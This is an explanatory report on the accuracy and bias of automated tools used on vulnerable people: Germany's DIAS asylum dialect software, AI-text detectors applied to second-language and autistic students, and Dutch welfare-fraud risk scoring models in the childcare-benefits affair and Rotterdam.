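*Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the German government's August 2022 answer to MPs, reports that DIAS recognised about 80% of Arabic dialects correctly until 2020, and about 85% after the office first retrained the models in 2021. The rate for Dari and Farsi was 73%. A second answer from November 2023, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, gives 87% for Arabic. Both times MPs asked for the error rate, and the government replied that it had no such figure because the results were only an indication of origin.

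If the 85% accuracy rate applied equally to all Arabic speakers, DIAS would name the wrong dialect for about 150 of every 1,000 truthful speakers, and its results would contradict their accounts. At 73% accuracy, the same would happen to about 270 of every 1,000 truthful speakers of Dari or Farsi.

How much a contradiction proves depends on how many applicants lie. In 2022, 22% of DIAS reports did not support what the applicant had said. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 applicants lied about their origin, and that DIAS contradicted 85 of them and 135 of the 900 who told the truth. That would be 220 contradictions, or 22%, and 61% of those applicants would be truthful. This is only an illustration, since other mixtures of lies and errors would also produce 22%, but the official figures do not rule it out.

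The rate is very unlikely to be equal for everyone. The government also published the share of reports that did not support the applicant, by nationality:

| Nationality | 2020 | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 10.9% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Algeria | 9.1% | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Iraq | 12.9% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| Syria | 27.0% | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Egypt | 18.2% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Sudan | 36.0% | 46.2% | 70.6% |
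| Yemen | Fewer than ten cases | 8.7% | 72.2% |

Some of the people contradicted were lying, so these are not error rates. But few people have a reason to pose as Moroccan, since Germany gave protection to only 2.2% of Moroccan applicants in 2025. The 3.0% is therefore probably close to the share of truthful Moroccans whom DIAS contradicted, and it is far below the 15% error rate implied by the average of 85%. If that average is right, the software may do worse on some other group, or officials may not count every wrong result as a contradiction, for instance when the claimed dialect comes a close second.

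The result for Syrians is harder to interpret. Until December 2024 Germany gave protection to nearly all of them, so other Arabic speakers had a strong motive to claim to be Syrian. The 29% could be mostly false claims by applicants or mostly errors by the software.

A sudden increase in lying is unlikely to explain the jump in the Yemeni figure from 8.7% to 72.2%. None of the five Arabic models is specific to Yemen or Sudan, and critics have said that DIAS performs poorly on both countries' many local varieties. However, the Yemeni and Sudanese figures probably come from very few people. The 72.2% would match 13 out of 18 or 26 out of 36, and the Sudanese 70.6% would match 12 out of 17. These results are a good reason to investigate, but samples that small can't give a reliable rate.

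The amount of training data also varies by dialect. In 2022 the office had 6,680 recordings of Levantine Arabic, 1,158 of Iraqi Arabic and 614 of Dari. An overall recognition rate can hide the effect of these differences. If half of the test recordings were Levantine, and DIAS recognised 95% of those but only 75% of the rest, the overall rate would be 85%.

The labels used to measure accuracy may also be wrong. The office says trained linguists check and label the training data for DIAS. If they label the test recordings as well, the 85% figure partly measures how often DIAS agrees with linguists, who make mistakes themselves.

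In the first half of 2024, only 9% of reports failed to support the applicant. Riemer and colleagues describe this as an improvement in accuracy, but the figure doesn't measure whether applicants' claims were true. A DIAS report would also support a Jordanian who falsely claimed to come from Daraa.

### Results from public research

Public contests show that the office's figure is plausible but may not hold in all conditions. *ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025* (Elleuch, Saidi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that won that year's contest in identifying spoken Arabic dialects, with 79.83% accuracy on eight dialects. This is lower than the office's 85%, but eight categories allow more errors than five, and the office trained DIAS partly on recordings of its own applicants, which the contestants did not have.

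The next contest tested systems on recordings from an unfamiliar source. Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026), in *NADI 2026*, collected new speech from 18 cities in six countries and did not tell the teams which of 20 possible countries they had chosen. Their baseline system scored 81.19% on recordings like those it was trained on and 28.70% on the new ones. The best entry reached 56.15%.

DIAS's task is easier, since confusing a Jordanian with a Palestinian would not count as a mistake when both speak Levantine. Training on the office's own telephone recordings should also help. But the drop shows that a classifier can score well on familiar recordings and still do worse on different kinds of speakers. According to Verfassungsblog, the office last properly checked its training data in 2023 and has bought no new data since. The recordings may therefore become less typical of current applicants.

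Such systems may also respond to the wrong feature of speech. Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, tested software that identifies languages. On two collections of English speech, a widely used model recognised 73% and 88% of recordings with mainstream accents as English, but only 56% to 57% of those with foreign accents. It often named the speaker's first language instead. When it misidentified Dutch speakers of English, it labelled the recording Dutch 83% of the time.

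To find out why, Bafna and Wiesner cut recordings into short pieces and put them in reverse order. This breaks up sentences, and the shortest pieces, a quarter of a second long, also break up many words. Accuracy barely fell, which suggests that the model relied on short sound patterns and made little use of vocabulary or grammar.

They did not test DIAS, which also analyses syntax and may be less prone to this error. Accent is a legitimate clue to dialect, but someone who learned Arabic as a second language, or has lived for years among speakers of another dialect, may use the words of one place with the sounds of another. A system that relies mainly on sound would misidentify where that person comes from, and these errors would mostly affect minorities and long-term migrants.

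### The interview as a check

The office says that DIAS only assists and that a person makes the decision. The government told MPs that the results have "no evidential character" and can neither confirm nor refute a claim about origin. If a report contradicts the applicant's account, the official must raise it at the interview, and the applicant can respond and offer other evidence. Internal guidelines forbid officials to grant or refuse protection based on the result alone.

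An interview can produce new evidence, as can a police stop after a live camera alert. An applicant can name the streets around their school or explain that their mother was Iraqi. The software can also help applicants. In 2022, 78% of reports supported what applicants had said, which may have made interviewers less suspicious of some people without papers.

However, the check is weaker because officials receive the report before the interview and use it to prepare their questions. Manzotti argues that this gives the software priority over the applicant's own account and is likely to prejudice the interviewer. Many people without papers also have no evidence of where they come from except their speech and their story, so officials have little else to weigh.

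Officials also get little help in judging the report. Verfassungsblog found that the office does not properly train them on the software's limits, or specifically on automation bias, and cannot say precisely how a result counts in the final decision. The BAMF's *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), a 27-page tutorial, explains which web browser to use and how to repeat a noisy recording but does not mention error rates. It is for the staff who make the recordings rather than the interviewers, but Mrkaja reports that the training documents released so far contain no rules for interpreting the results.

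An official who knew the limits of DIAS could weigh a contradiction according to where else the applicant might come from. Suppose an applicant claims to be Syrian. If the realistic alternative is Morocco, a contradiction is moderately strong evidence of a false claim, because DIAS should usually contradict a Moroccan who claims to be Syrian. With the 85% rate, it would multiply the odds of a false claim by between five and six. If the realistic alternative is Jordan, a contradiction is almost no evidence, because DIAS would be about as likely to contradict the claim whether the applicant was Jordanian or Syrian.

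A university in Nuremberg evaluated DIAS in 2024, but by June 2026 the office had not published the results or set a date for publishing them. Verfassungsblog found no pending court case about the software. In February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the office's practice of reading applicants' phones without first considering less intrusive methods, but that judgment did not concern DIAS. Applicants can hardly challenge a result if they cannot find out how the software reached it or how much it counted in the decision. In 2024 courts gave protection to 6,913 people whom the office had rejected, but no published figures show how many of them had a DIAS report against them.

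### Human language analysts

Before DIAS, the office relied on people to analyse applicants' speech. It commissioned 1,405 analyses in 2016, up from 431 in 2015, according to the Associated Press' *Germany to test dialect analysis software on asylum-seekers* (2017). In 2022, DIAS probably produced about 6,500 reports that did not support the applicant. The software cost €831,060 in 2021, or about €55 per use, so the office can afford to test far more people than it could with human experts.

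Human analysis remains the usual method elsewhere in Europe. In 2022, seven EU countries and Switzerland used language analysis, and only Germany had automated it. Like the software, human analysts infer where someone grew up, not their nationality, so this weakness predates the software.

There is little evidence on how accurately human experts identify dialects. Tobias Bocklet, a Nuremberg academic who has worked with BAMF on DIAS since late 2023, said at a BAMF event in June 2024 that the software identified 86% of dialects correctly and human experts just under 77%. At those rates, replacing DIAS with experts would raise the number of truthful applicants whose account of their origin is contradicted from 140 in every 1,000 to about 230.

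The comparison may well be unfair to the experts. The evaluation is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how many experts took part, what they knew about the dialects, or whether they heard the same short recordings. In a real case, an analyst works from a longer sample. The linguist Monika Schmid argued in IBTimes UK's *Germany to use speech recognition software to trace origin of refugees* that humans and machines can both easily be wrong, but "humans are probably better at realizing this". An analyst can notice that someone is mixing dialects or copying the interpreter, and decline to give an answer.

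Using both methods might work better than either alone. If an expert with a 23% error rate reviewed every contradiction, and the expert's mistakes were independent of the software's, the number of truthful applicants contradicted would fall from 140 to about 32 per 1,000. The real improvement would be smaller, since both could err on a speaker with a mixed background. But German officials can order an expert analysis only in exceptional cases, if doubts remain after the interview, and the office does not count how often they do.

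Human analysts also lack common standards. *CELIA*, a description of a European project by the Dutch immigration service (IND), says that EU law has no uniform procedure for language assessment and that scientific standards have yet to be agreed. The project is developing training and certification for analysts, and ways to validate automatic tools, which EU law treats as high-risk in asylum cases. Its first phase runs until 2027 and covers only Arabic.

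The EU's asylum agency wants a shared European tool that would test applicants first, with a pool of human analysts for doubtful cases. Manzotti expects border authorities to use the tool during the initial screening of new arrivals, which they must finish within seven days at the border and three days inland. Analysts would probably become involved only after the screening had helped decide whether an applicant gets the full asylum procedure or a faster one with fewer safeguards.

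## AI-text detectors and students writing in a second language

A widely reported 2023 study found that AI-text detectors, which many universities use to check students' work, wrongly flagged most of a set of English essays by Chinese students. The best detectors now rarely flag human writing by mistake, and recent tests of them have not found a higher error rate for second-language writers, but at least one commercial tool still wrongly flags these writers more often than native speakers. A flag is also harder to check than a face-recognition match, because the reviewer usually has nothing to compare the essay with.

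### How detectors work

Many early detectors measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "I look forward to hearing from", for example, nearly all of the probability goes to "you". The detector works through the essay, notes the probability of each word the writer used, and combines them:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

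N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words), and pᵢ is the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Chatbots write by choosing probable words, so their text tends to have low perplexity, and the detector flags anything below a threshold. Some tools also measure "burstiness", or how much the perplexity varies within a document, because people tend to vary their sentences more than chatbots do.

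Some human writing is predictable too. A student with a limited English vocabulary uses common words in common combinations, which are the ones a language model predicts best. Mistakes in grammar or spelling make writing less predictable. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found that mistakes mattered more in Czech, where learners' essays had higher perplexity than those of native-speaking schoolchildren. In English, the plain vocabulary mattered more. On the essays from the 2023 study, their averages work out at a perplexity of about 12 for the Chinese students and 20 for American pupils. Such a detector may therefore be most likely to wrongly flag a careful student who sticks to familiar words and makes few mistakes.

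Newer detectors are often classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company, Pangram Labs, trained one. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier and had chatbots write close imitations of some of them. They trained a first version on these pairs and ran it on the remaining human documents. They then added the documents it wrongly flagged as AI-written to the training set, along with new AI imitations of them, and trained the classifier again. This focuses training on the human writing that the classifier is most likely to get wrong, so it should reduce errors on plain English if the human documents include enough essays by English learners.

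### The 2023 study

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven widely used detectors on human-written essays. Of these, 91 were practice essays for the TOEFL English test, from a Chinese education forum, and 88 were by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. At least one flagged 89 of the 91, so a teacher who suspected a student and kept trying detectors would almost always have found one that flagged the essay.

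The two sets differed in topic and in the writers' ages as well as in first language, so the comparison alone does not prove that language caused the gap. A second experiment gives better evidence that it did. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When they had it simplify the vocabulary in the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

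The detectors were mostly responding to simple English, so they flagged the TOEFL essays less often after a chatbot had rewritten parts of them.

### Whether the bias remains

Later tests have mostly been much more favourable. ETS, the company behind the disputed English tests in Britain, built its own detectors for essays in the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. Jiang, a research scientist there, reported accuracy close to 100% and no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. That shows an unbiased detector is possible, but ETS designed these for its own exam, and universities generally buy theirs from other companies.

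Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested two commercial tools on applications to an American master's programme. The essays from 2020 to 2022 were almost certainly written by people, since ChatGPT came out one day before the last deadline. They found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. By a rough calculation from their figures, GPTZero wrongly flagged only about 30 applicants, which is too few to rule out a doubling of the risk for one group, though a gap like the one in 2023 would have been obvious. The applicants were applying to a selective school, so their English was probably better than that of many first-year students.

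Al Ali and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they ran Plagramme, another commercial detector, on the original 2023 essays. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is lower than the old average of 61%, but the gap between the two groups is still large. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so a tool can treat the groups differently for reasons other than perplexity.

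Free detectors are much less predictable. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The study had no comparison group of native writers, so a detector that flagged everything may have flagged their work just as often. Professional editing of the same manuscripts cut one detector's false positive rate from 17% to 8% but raised another's from 25% to 32%, so polishing their English would not reliably protect students.

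Other comparisons did not separate writers by first language, but they help show which tools are accurate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with a free one based on the RoBERTa model, using reviews, news, blogs, novels and CVs. The commercial tools had false positive rates of 1% or less on longer texts, according to The Decoder, while free tools misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to BFI, the Chicago institute that published the study. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the commercial tools on 495 passages by established writers. Davalos and Yin (2024) tested detectors on 500 application essays written just before ChatGPT's release for the *Businessweek* article *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial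 Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts.

| Detector | Human writing tested | False positive rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Scientific abstracts | 0.02% | *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* |
| Pangram | Essays by Asian undergraduates learning English | 0.09% | Emi and Spero (the company) |
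| Pangram | Master's application essays | 0.0–0.1% | Isley and colleagues |
| GPTZero | Master's application essays | 0.1–0.3% | Isley and colleagues |
| GPTZero and Pangram | Passages by established writers | 0% | Epoch AI |
| Originality.ai | Passages by established writers | 4% | Epoch AI |
| GPTZero and Copyleaks | College application essays | 1–2% | Davalos and Yin |
| Plagramme | TOEFL essays by Chinese students | 23% | Al Ali and colleagues |
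| Plagramme | Essays by American eighth-graders | 0% | Al Ali and colleagues |
| RoBERTa (free) | Manuscripts by non-native academics | 93% | Park and colleagues |

The early finding therefore no longer seems to hold for Pangram or GPTZero, though it still holds for Plagramme, at least on those essays. Many free detectors are unfit for use on anyone, including native speakers.

The evidence is weakest for Turnitin, which many universities use. Turnitin says it wrongly flags 0.51% of academic documents, according to *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, an article by its competitor Pangram. Turnitin told Davalos and Yin that its internal tests showed no false accusations of second-language students, but it refused to let them test the software. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that Turnitin had earlier reported a significant difference between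 native and non-native writers on texts under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum. A university could check for such a difference by running the tool on its students' essays from before 2022, sorted by first language.

### Human writing with AI edits

Detectors' low false positive rates apply to text that no AI has touched, and many students now use AI to correct their English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a test in which AI lightly edited human-written abstracts. Pangram then flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%, although neither had flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. Davalos and Yin found that Grammarly, a popular writing assistant, could turn an essay from "100% human" to "100% AI" when asked to improve the text, but that its spelling and grammar corrections made little difference.

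When a detector flags an essay that a student wrote and then used AI to reword, the flag is a false positive if the university allows that use. If the university forbids it, the flag is correct but could make a minor breach look like an essay written entirely by AI. Second-language students have more reason to want this help, so they will probably receive more of these flags even from a detector with no bias against their own prose.

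The false positive rate also depends on which labels are counted. GPTZero and Pangram can classify a document as partly AI-written. When Isley and colleagues counted those labels too, Pangram's false positive rate rose to between 1.4% and 2.8% of essays, many times the rate in the table.

### Orion Newby's essay

One of the best-documented disputes concerns Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York. Newby is autistic and is not reported to be a second-language writer, so his case is evidence of how universities handle flags rather than of language bias. Most of the details come from the court's decision in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026).

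In November 2024, during his first semester, Newby submitted a history essay that he had worked on with a tutor from the university's support programme for students with disabilities. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero and reported him for using AI. The main evidence was a Turnitin score of 100%. Oelze also wrote that the essay did not have the voice he associated with Newby "(or any college student)", according to Newsday. Oelze and Newby disagree about whether Newby admitted using Grammarly.

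Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. Detectors often miss AI text, so these results were not strong evidence of innocence, but the university was relying on the same kind of evidence.

It is unclear who decided the case. The academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Oelze then emailed Newby to say that he had expected LaCombe's office to make its own decision and that the system seemed to treat students as responsible by default. He encouraged Newby to object. Newby appealed, and two days later LaCombe, who had issued the first decision, rejected the appeal, saying that a group of faculty had reviewed the evidence.

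The penalty was only a workshop on plagiarism, but a second offence could have led to expulsion. The family sued, and in January 2026, 14 months after the accusation, Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. She held that Oelze's email undermined the accusation, that LaCombe had ignored the other two detectors, and that an appeal to the same person was not meaningful. Newby had also been entitled to an adviser. His mother told Newsday that the case had cost the family a six-figure sum.

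In Orion Newby's lawsuit against Adelphi University, Judge Marber ruled on whether the university had a rational basis for its decision against him and had followed its own rules. Newby won, but the ruling did not establish who wrote the essay. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* incorrectly reported that the court found he had not used AI.

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reported that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. A nursing student called Madeleine waited six months for the university to clear her, with "results withheld" on her transcript while she applied for jobs. Staff asked some students for their notes and internet search histories. The university called the referral figures "substantially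 overstated" and said it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including any that rested on Turnitin alone. However, Bergin saw documents suggesting that staff had regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

The quarter of cases that were dismissed is not the software's error rate, because some of those students may have cheated without leaving proof, and some of the students found guilty may have been innocent.

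### How many flags would be wrong at one university

In the admissions data, the share of flags that were right depended heavily on the base rate of AI use. In 2020, GPTZero flagged 0.7% of applicants, and practically every flag was wrong because ChatGPT did not exist yet. In 2025, it flagged 56%. If its false positive rate was still about 0.8% of honest applicants, more than 99% of those flags were right.

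A university that screens coursework is likely to be somewhere in between. Suppose, for illustration, that:

- students submit 100,000 essays a year, Pangram's figure for a large research university;
- second-language students write 20,000 of them;
- AI wrote 10% of the essays in each group;
- the detector catches 80% of those;
- it wrongly flags 0.5% of human essays, close to Turnitin's stated rate.

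The table compares this detector with one that wrongly flags 23% of second-language students' essays, as Plagramme did with the TOEFL essays.

| | Same error rate for both groups | 23% for second-language students |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| False flags, first-language students | 360 | 360 |
| False flags, second-language students | 90 | 4,140 |
| Precision, first-language students | 95% | 95% |
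| Precision, second-language students | 95% | 28% |

The biased detector would usually be wrong when it flagged a second-language student, and a teacher who had learned to trust it with other students would have no warning.

Even the better detector would produce 450 false accusations a year if the university acted on every flag. Its precision would fall to 62% if AI wrote only 1% of the essays, and it would also fall if more cheats disguised their work. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI texts after a "humanizer" program rewrote them. If three-quarters of the cheats in the example used one and escaped, precision would drop from 95% to about 82%, and the detector would still flag just as many innocent students.

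The risk also builds up over a degree. An honest student who submits 24 essays, each with a 0.5% chance of a false flag, has an 11% chance of at least one. This assumes that errors are independent, although a detector might repeatedly flag the same students because they write plainly. The admissions data suggest that independence is a fair approximation. Counting partial flags, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.4% of essays in 2020. Each applicant had five essays, and 6.3% of applicants had at least one flagged, compared with the 6.8% expected if errors were independent.

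### What the teacher can check

Staff who investigate a flag seldom know for certain whether the student used AI. A plagiarism checker shows the source a student copied, so anyone can compare the two texts. An AI detector gives only a verdict and a score, and staff have no original to compare with the student's work, since the chatbot's text may have existed only on the student's screen.

Having a person reread a flagged essay adds little evidence about who wrote it. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of them labelled AI-written. The researchers did not know for certain who wrote the essays, so they used GPTZero's verdicts as the answer key. Given one AI essay and one human essay, an officer would have rated the AI essay more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When officers leaned towards AI, they were right 68% of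 the time, so their suspicion roughly doubled the odds that AI had written the essay.

These results are also the best argument for using detectors. If AI wrote 10% of essays, it would have written about 19% of those a reader suspected without a detector, compared with 95% of those flagged by the better detector in the example. Teachers at a university that bans detectors will still suspect students, and some may be especially suspicious when a second-language student writes well. Doing nothing about AI use is also unfair to honest students. In the 2025 admissions round, most applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written, although the programme prohibited using AI.

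A sensible policy would treat a flag from a well-tested detector as a reason to look for other evidence. Turnitin says its score should not be the only basis for action against a student. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* calls a high score a prompt for investigation, in which staff may ask students to explain their essays. Drafts and a document's editing history can also help. But investigating takes time, and a Melbourne tutor told UMSU, the university's student union, that tutors are paid for 30 minutes per essay.

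Students who fear a flag may start collecting evidence in advance that they wrote their own work. Moira Olmsted, an autistic student in the United States, received a zero after a detector flagged her work. Her university changed the grade but warned her that it would treat another flag like plagiarism. She began recording her screen while she wrote. Ken Sahib, a multilingual student who grew up mostly in Italy, also received a zero, and his teacher told him that every tool had given the same result. Detectors that respond to the same plain style can make the same mistake, so their agreement may prove little.

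Asking a student to discuss the essay is probably the best check, because someone who wrote it should be able to explain its argument and sources. The discussion needs care with second-language students, who may write much better than they speak, especially when someone has just accused them of cheating.

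## Welfare-fraud scores in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority and the cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam have used machine learning to choose whose benefits to check. The tax authority's model disproportionately selected single parents, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. But much of the harm in the scandal that followed came from harsh rules, which officials also applied to families the model had not selected. Amsterdam later took great care to build a fair model. The city abandoned it after a trial showed that its bias had changed direction and that it was no better than caseworkers at identifying claims worth investigating.

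### The childcare-benefits affair

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance and checks the details later, so a family that made a mistake may owe a large sum by the time anyone notices. From 2011, politicians pushed the office to concentrate on fraud, especially after a criminal gang brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

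In 2013 the office introduced a "risk classification model" for childcare and rent benefits. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains how it worked. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims. Each month it compared new and changed claims with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave each claim a score from 0 to 1. Staff checked the claims with the highest scores, in principle including every claim above 0.8. They had to finish checking a new claim before the office could pay it.

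A person therefore made every decision about money, but the system did not show staff why it had selected a claim.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The regulator found records of its use from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on whether they live in the country lawfully, but the model did not check this. The regulator ruled that using nationality in this way was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory.

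The model treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch, although some news reports, including NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), said that holding a second nationality had affected people's chances of getting the benefit. The office had unlawfully kept records of second nationalities for more than 1.4 million people, but the model did not use them. Officials also used nationality outside the model. When looking for organised fraud, they counted claims by nationality, and in two investigations they requested the details of every applicant of a particular nationality.

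The finance ministry's April 2022 analysis, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, compared the childcare claimants whom the model selected with everyone who received the benefit:

| | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Applicant's average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median time since receiving a citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

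By these figures, the model was roughly six times as likely to select a recipient without Dutch nationality as a Dutch one. Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation, because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so can build up the largest debts if a claim is wrong.

Removing nationality from the model did little to change whom it selected. The office dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors. In one month of 2019, 21% of the thousand highest-scoring childcare claims still came from people without Dutch nationality, compared with under 5% of the rest. The model still used information that could stand in for nationality, such as the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which the office's privacy assessment described as a way to tell how long someone had been in the country.

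### Harm from the model and harm from the rules

Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or migrants' children, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Some had to repay thousands of euros, and the debts pushed some families into poverty. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

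The model cannot have caused all the harm in the affair. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office whose methods two outside professors checked, found that the model selected nearly 93,000 claims from just over 80,000 people. About 5,500 of those people are also officially recognised victims of the affair. If that count is comparable with the total of nearly 35,000 recognised victims, the model selected about a sixth of them, and most victims probably came to the office's attention in some other way.

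The study also compared 600 childcare claims that the model had selected with 600 that the office had checked only because the benefit was large. Officials handled the two groups in much the same way. The researchers had chosen 100 of the claims in each group because they came from known victims. Among the remaining 500 in each group, 146 of the people selected by the model were recognised victims, compared with 145 of those checked because of the size of their benefit.

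This is good evidence that the checks were harsh however a family was selected. But it doesn't show whether people selected by the model lost their benefits more often, because the researchers deliberately took equal numbers of cases with stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from each group.

In 100 childcare cases where the model selected a claim and the office then stopped the benefit, the files show that staff had written to 92 people for information and that 88 of them did not reply in full. The law required the office to send a reminder before it stopped a payment, but staff sent a reminder to six of the 88.

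The office applied the label "intent or gross negligence" to nearly 12% of the childcare claims that the model selected, and people with that label could be refused a payment plan. At times it applied the label automatically to anyone whose debt exceeded a certain amount.

These practices also make it hard to say how accurate the model was. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the claims it selected, but that share may overstate its precision, since some benefits may have been cut only because nobody answered a letter. In the sample of 600 childcare claims, 67 people objected or asked for a review, and 46 of them succeeded. People who object probably have better cases than people who don't, so their success rate is not the error rate for all claims, but officials were clearly wrong fairly often.

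The model's role was to select people for these checks, and it selected poor single parents and foreigners far more often than anyone else. Under the rules in force, a small mistake could lead to a ruinous debt. With gentler rules, a false flag would have meant a late payment and some paperwork.

The tax authority did further harm with a blacklist of people it suspected of fraud. The list included 270,000 people, many of them wrongly labelled as fraudsters, according to the Associated Press's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The regulator fined the authority €3.7 million for the list, having already fined it €2.75 million for discrimination in the childcare affair.

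Two parliamentary inquiries put most of the blame on people and laws. The first found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, according to a letter from the Dutch cabinet. The second, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", February 2024), blamed badly designed legislation, officials who treated people as fraudsters for small mistakes, and a prolonged failure by the branches of the state. It also criticised the model for having no statistically relevant indicators and no correction for bias, and the office for confusing the risk of an error with the risk of fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobe Machines* (2021) traces the strict approach to Dutch politics in the 1980s and 1990s, long before the model existed.

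The office stopped running the model in November 2019 and formally abandoned it in July 2020. By December 2024 it was testing a new one for rent benefit, saying it could not check every claim by hand. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) discusses a news report that the data protection regulator considered more than 50 of the tax authority's other algorithms illegal. The tax authority called this exaggerated, saying the regulator had expressed only serious doubts.

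### Rotterdam's risk score

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them with a model first built by the consulting firm Accenture, and investigated those at the top of the list. Investigators could request bank statements or visit people's homes. One mother said that investigators went through her laundry, counted toothbrushes and asked her intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint.

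More is known about this model than almost any other of its kind because the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained it. The city handed over the model and its code after long negotiations and accidentally disclosed the training data in a file of charts. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes the tests, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reproduces WIRED's account.

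The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, language skills and the length of their last relationship. Of these, 54 were caseworkers' judgements, some about appearance or attitude. The model recorded free-text comments only as a 1 if a caseworker had written one and a 0 if not, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree was a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and the answers led to a number. Each new tree corrected some of the errors left by the earlier ones, and the combined numbers gave a score between 0 and 1. The city typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores each year. It might skip someone it had checked recently, so anyone in the top 10% was at risk of investigation.

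The journalists first compared the model's scores for real groups in the data, such as parents and people without children. Because such groups differ in many ways, they then made copies of the data in which they changed only one trait. For example, they made everybody a man in one copy and a woman in another, so any difference between the two sets of scores had to come from the model's treatment of sex.

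Poor Dutch language skills had one of the largest effects. When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when they set it to fluent. Scoring everyone as a woman rather than a man raised the number flagged by a quarter. Parents were slightly more than twice as likely as other people to be in the high-risk group, but changing only whether people had children had a small effect. Most of the difference therefore came from things that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship.

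Small effects on the score can add up. The journalists started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th on a list where 30,000th was the most suspicious. They then changed the profile to a woman with two children who had left a long relationship and had trouble paying bills. The new profile ranked about 28,700th, well inside the most suspicious 10%. None of these changes is evidence of fraud, and money trouble is a common reason to need welfare.

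Lighthouse and WIRED did not have the outcomes of individual investigations, so they could show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not that it was wrong about them more often. If parents broke the rules more often, even a perfectly accurate model would flag them more often. The journalists also tested the model on its training data, which was not representative of all recipients, and some of the profiles they altered may have combined traits that rarely occur together.

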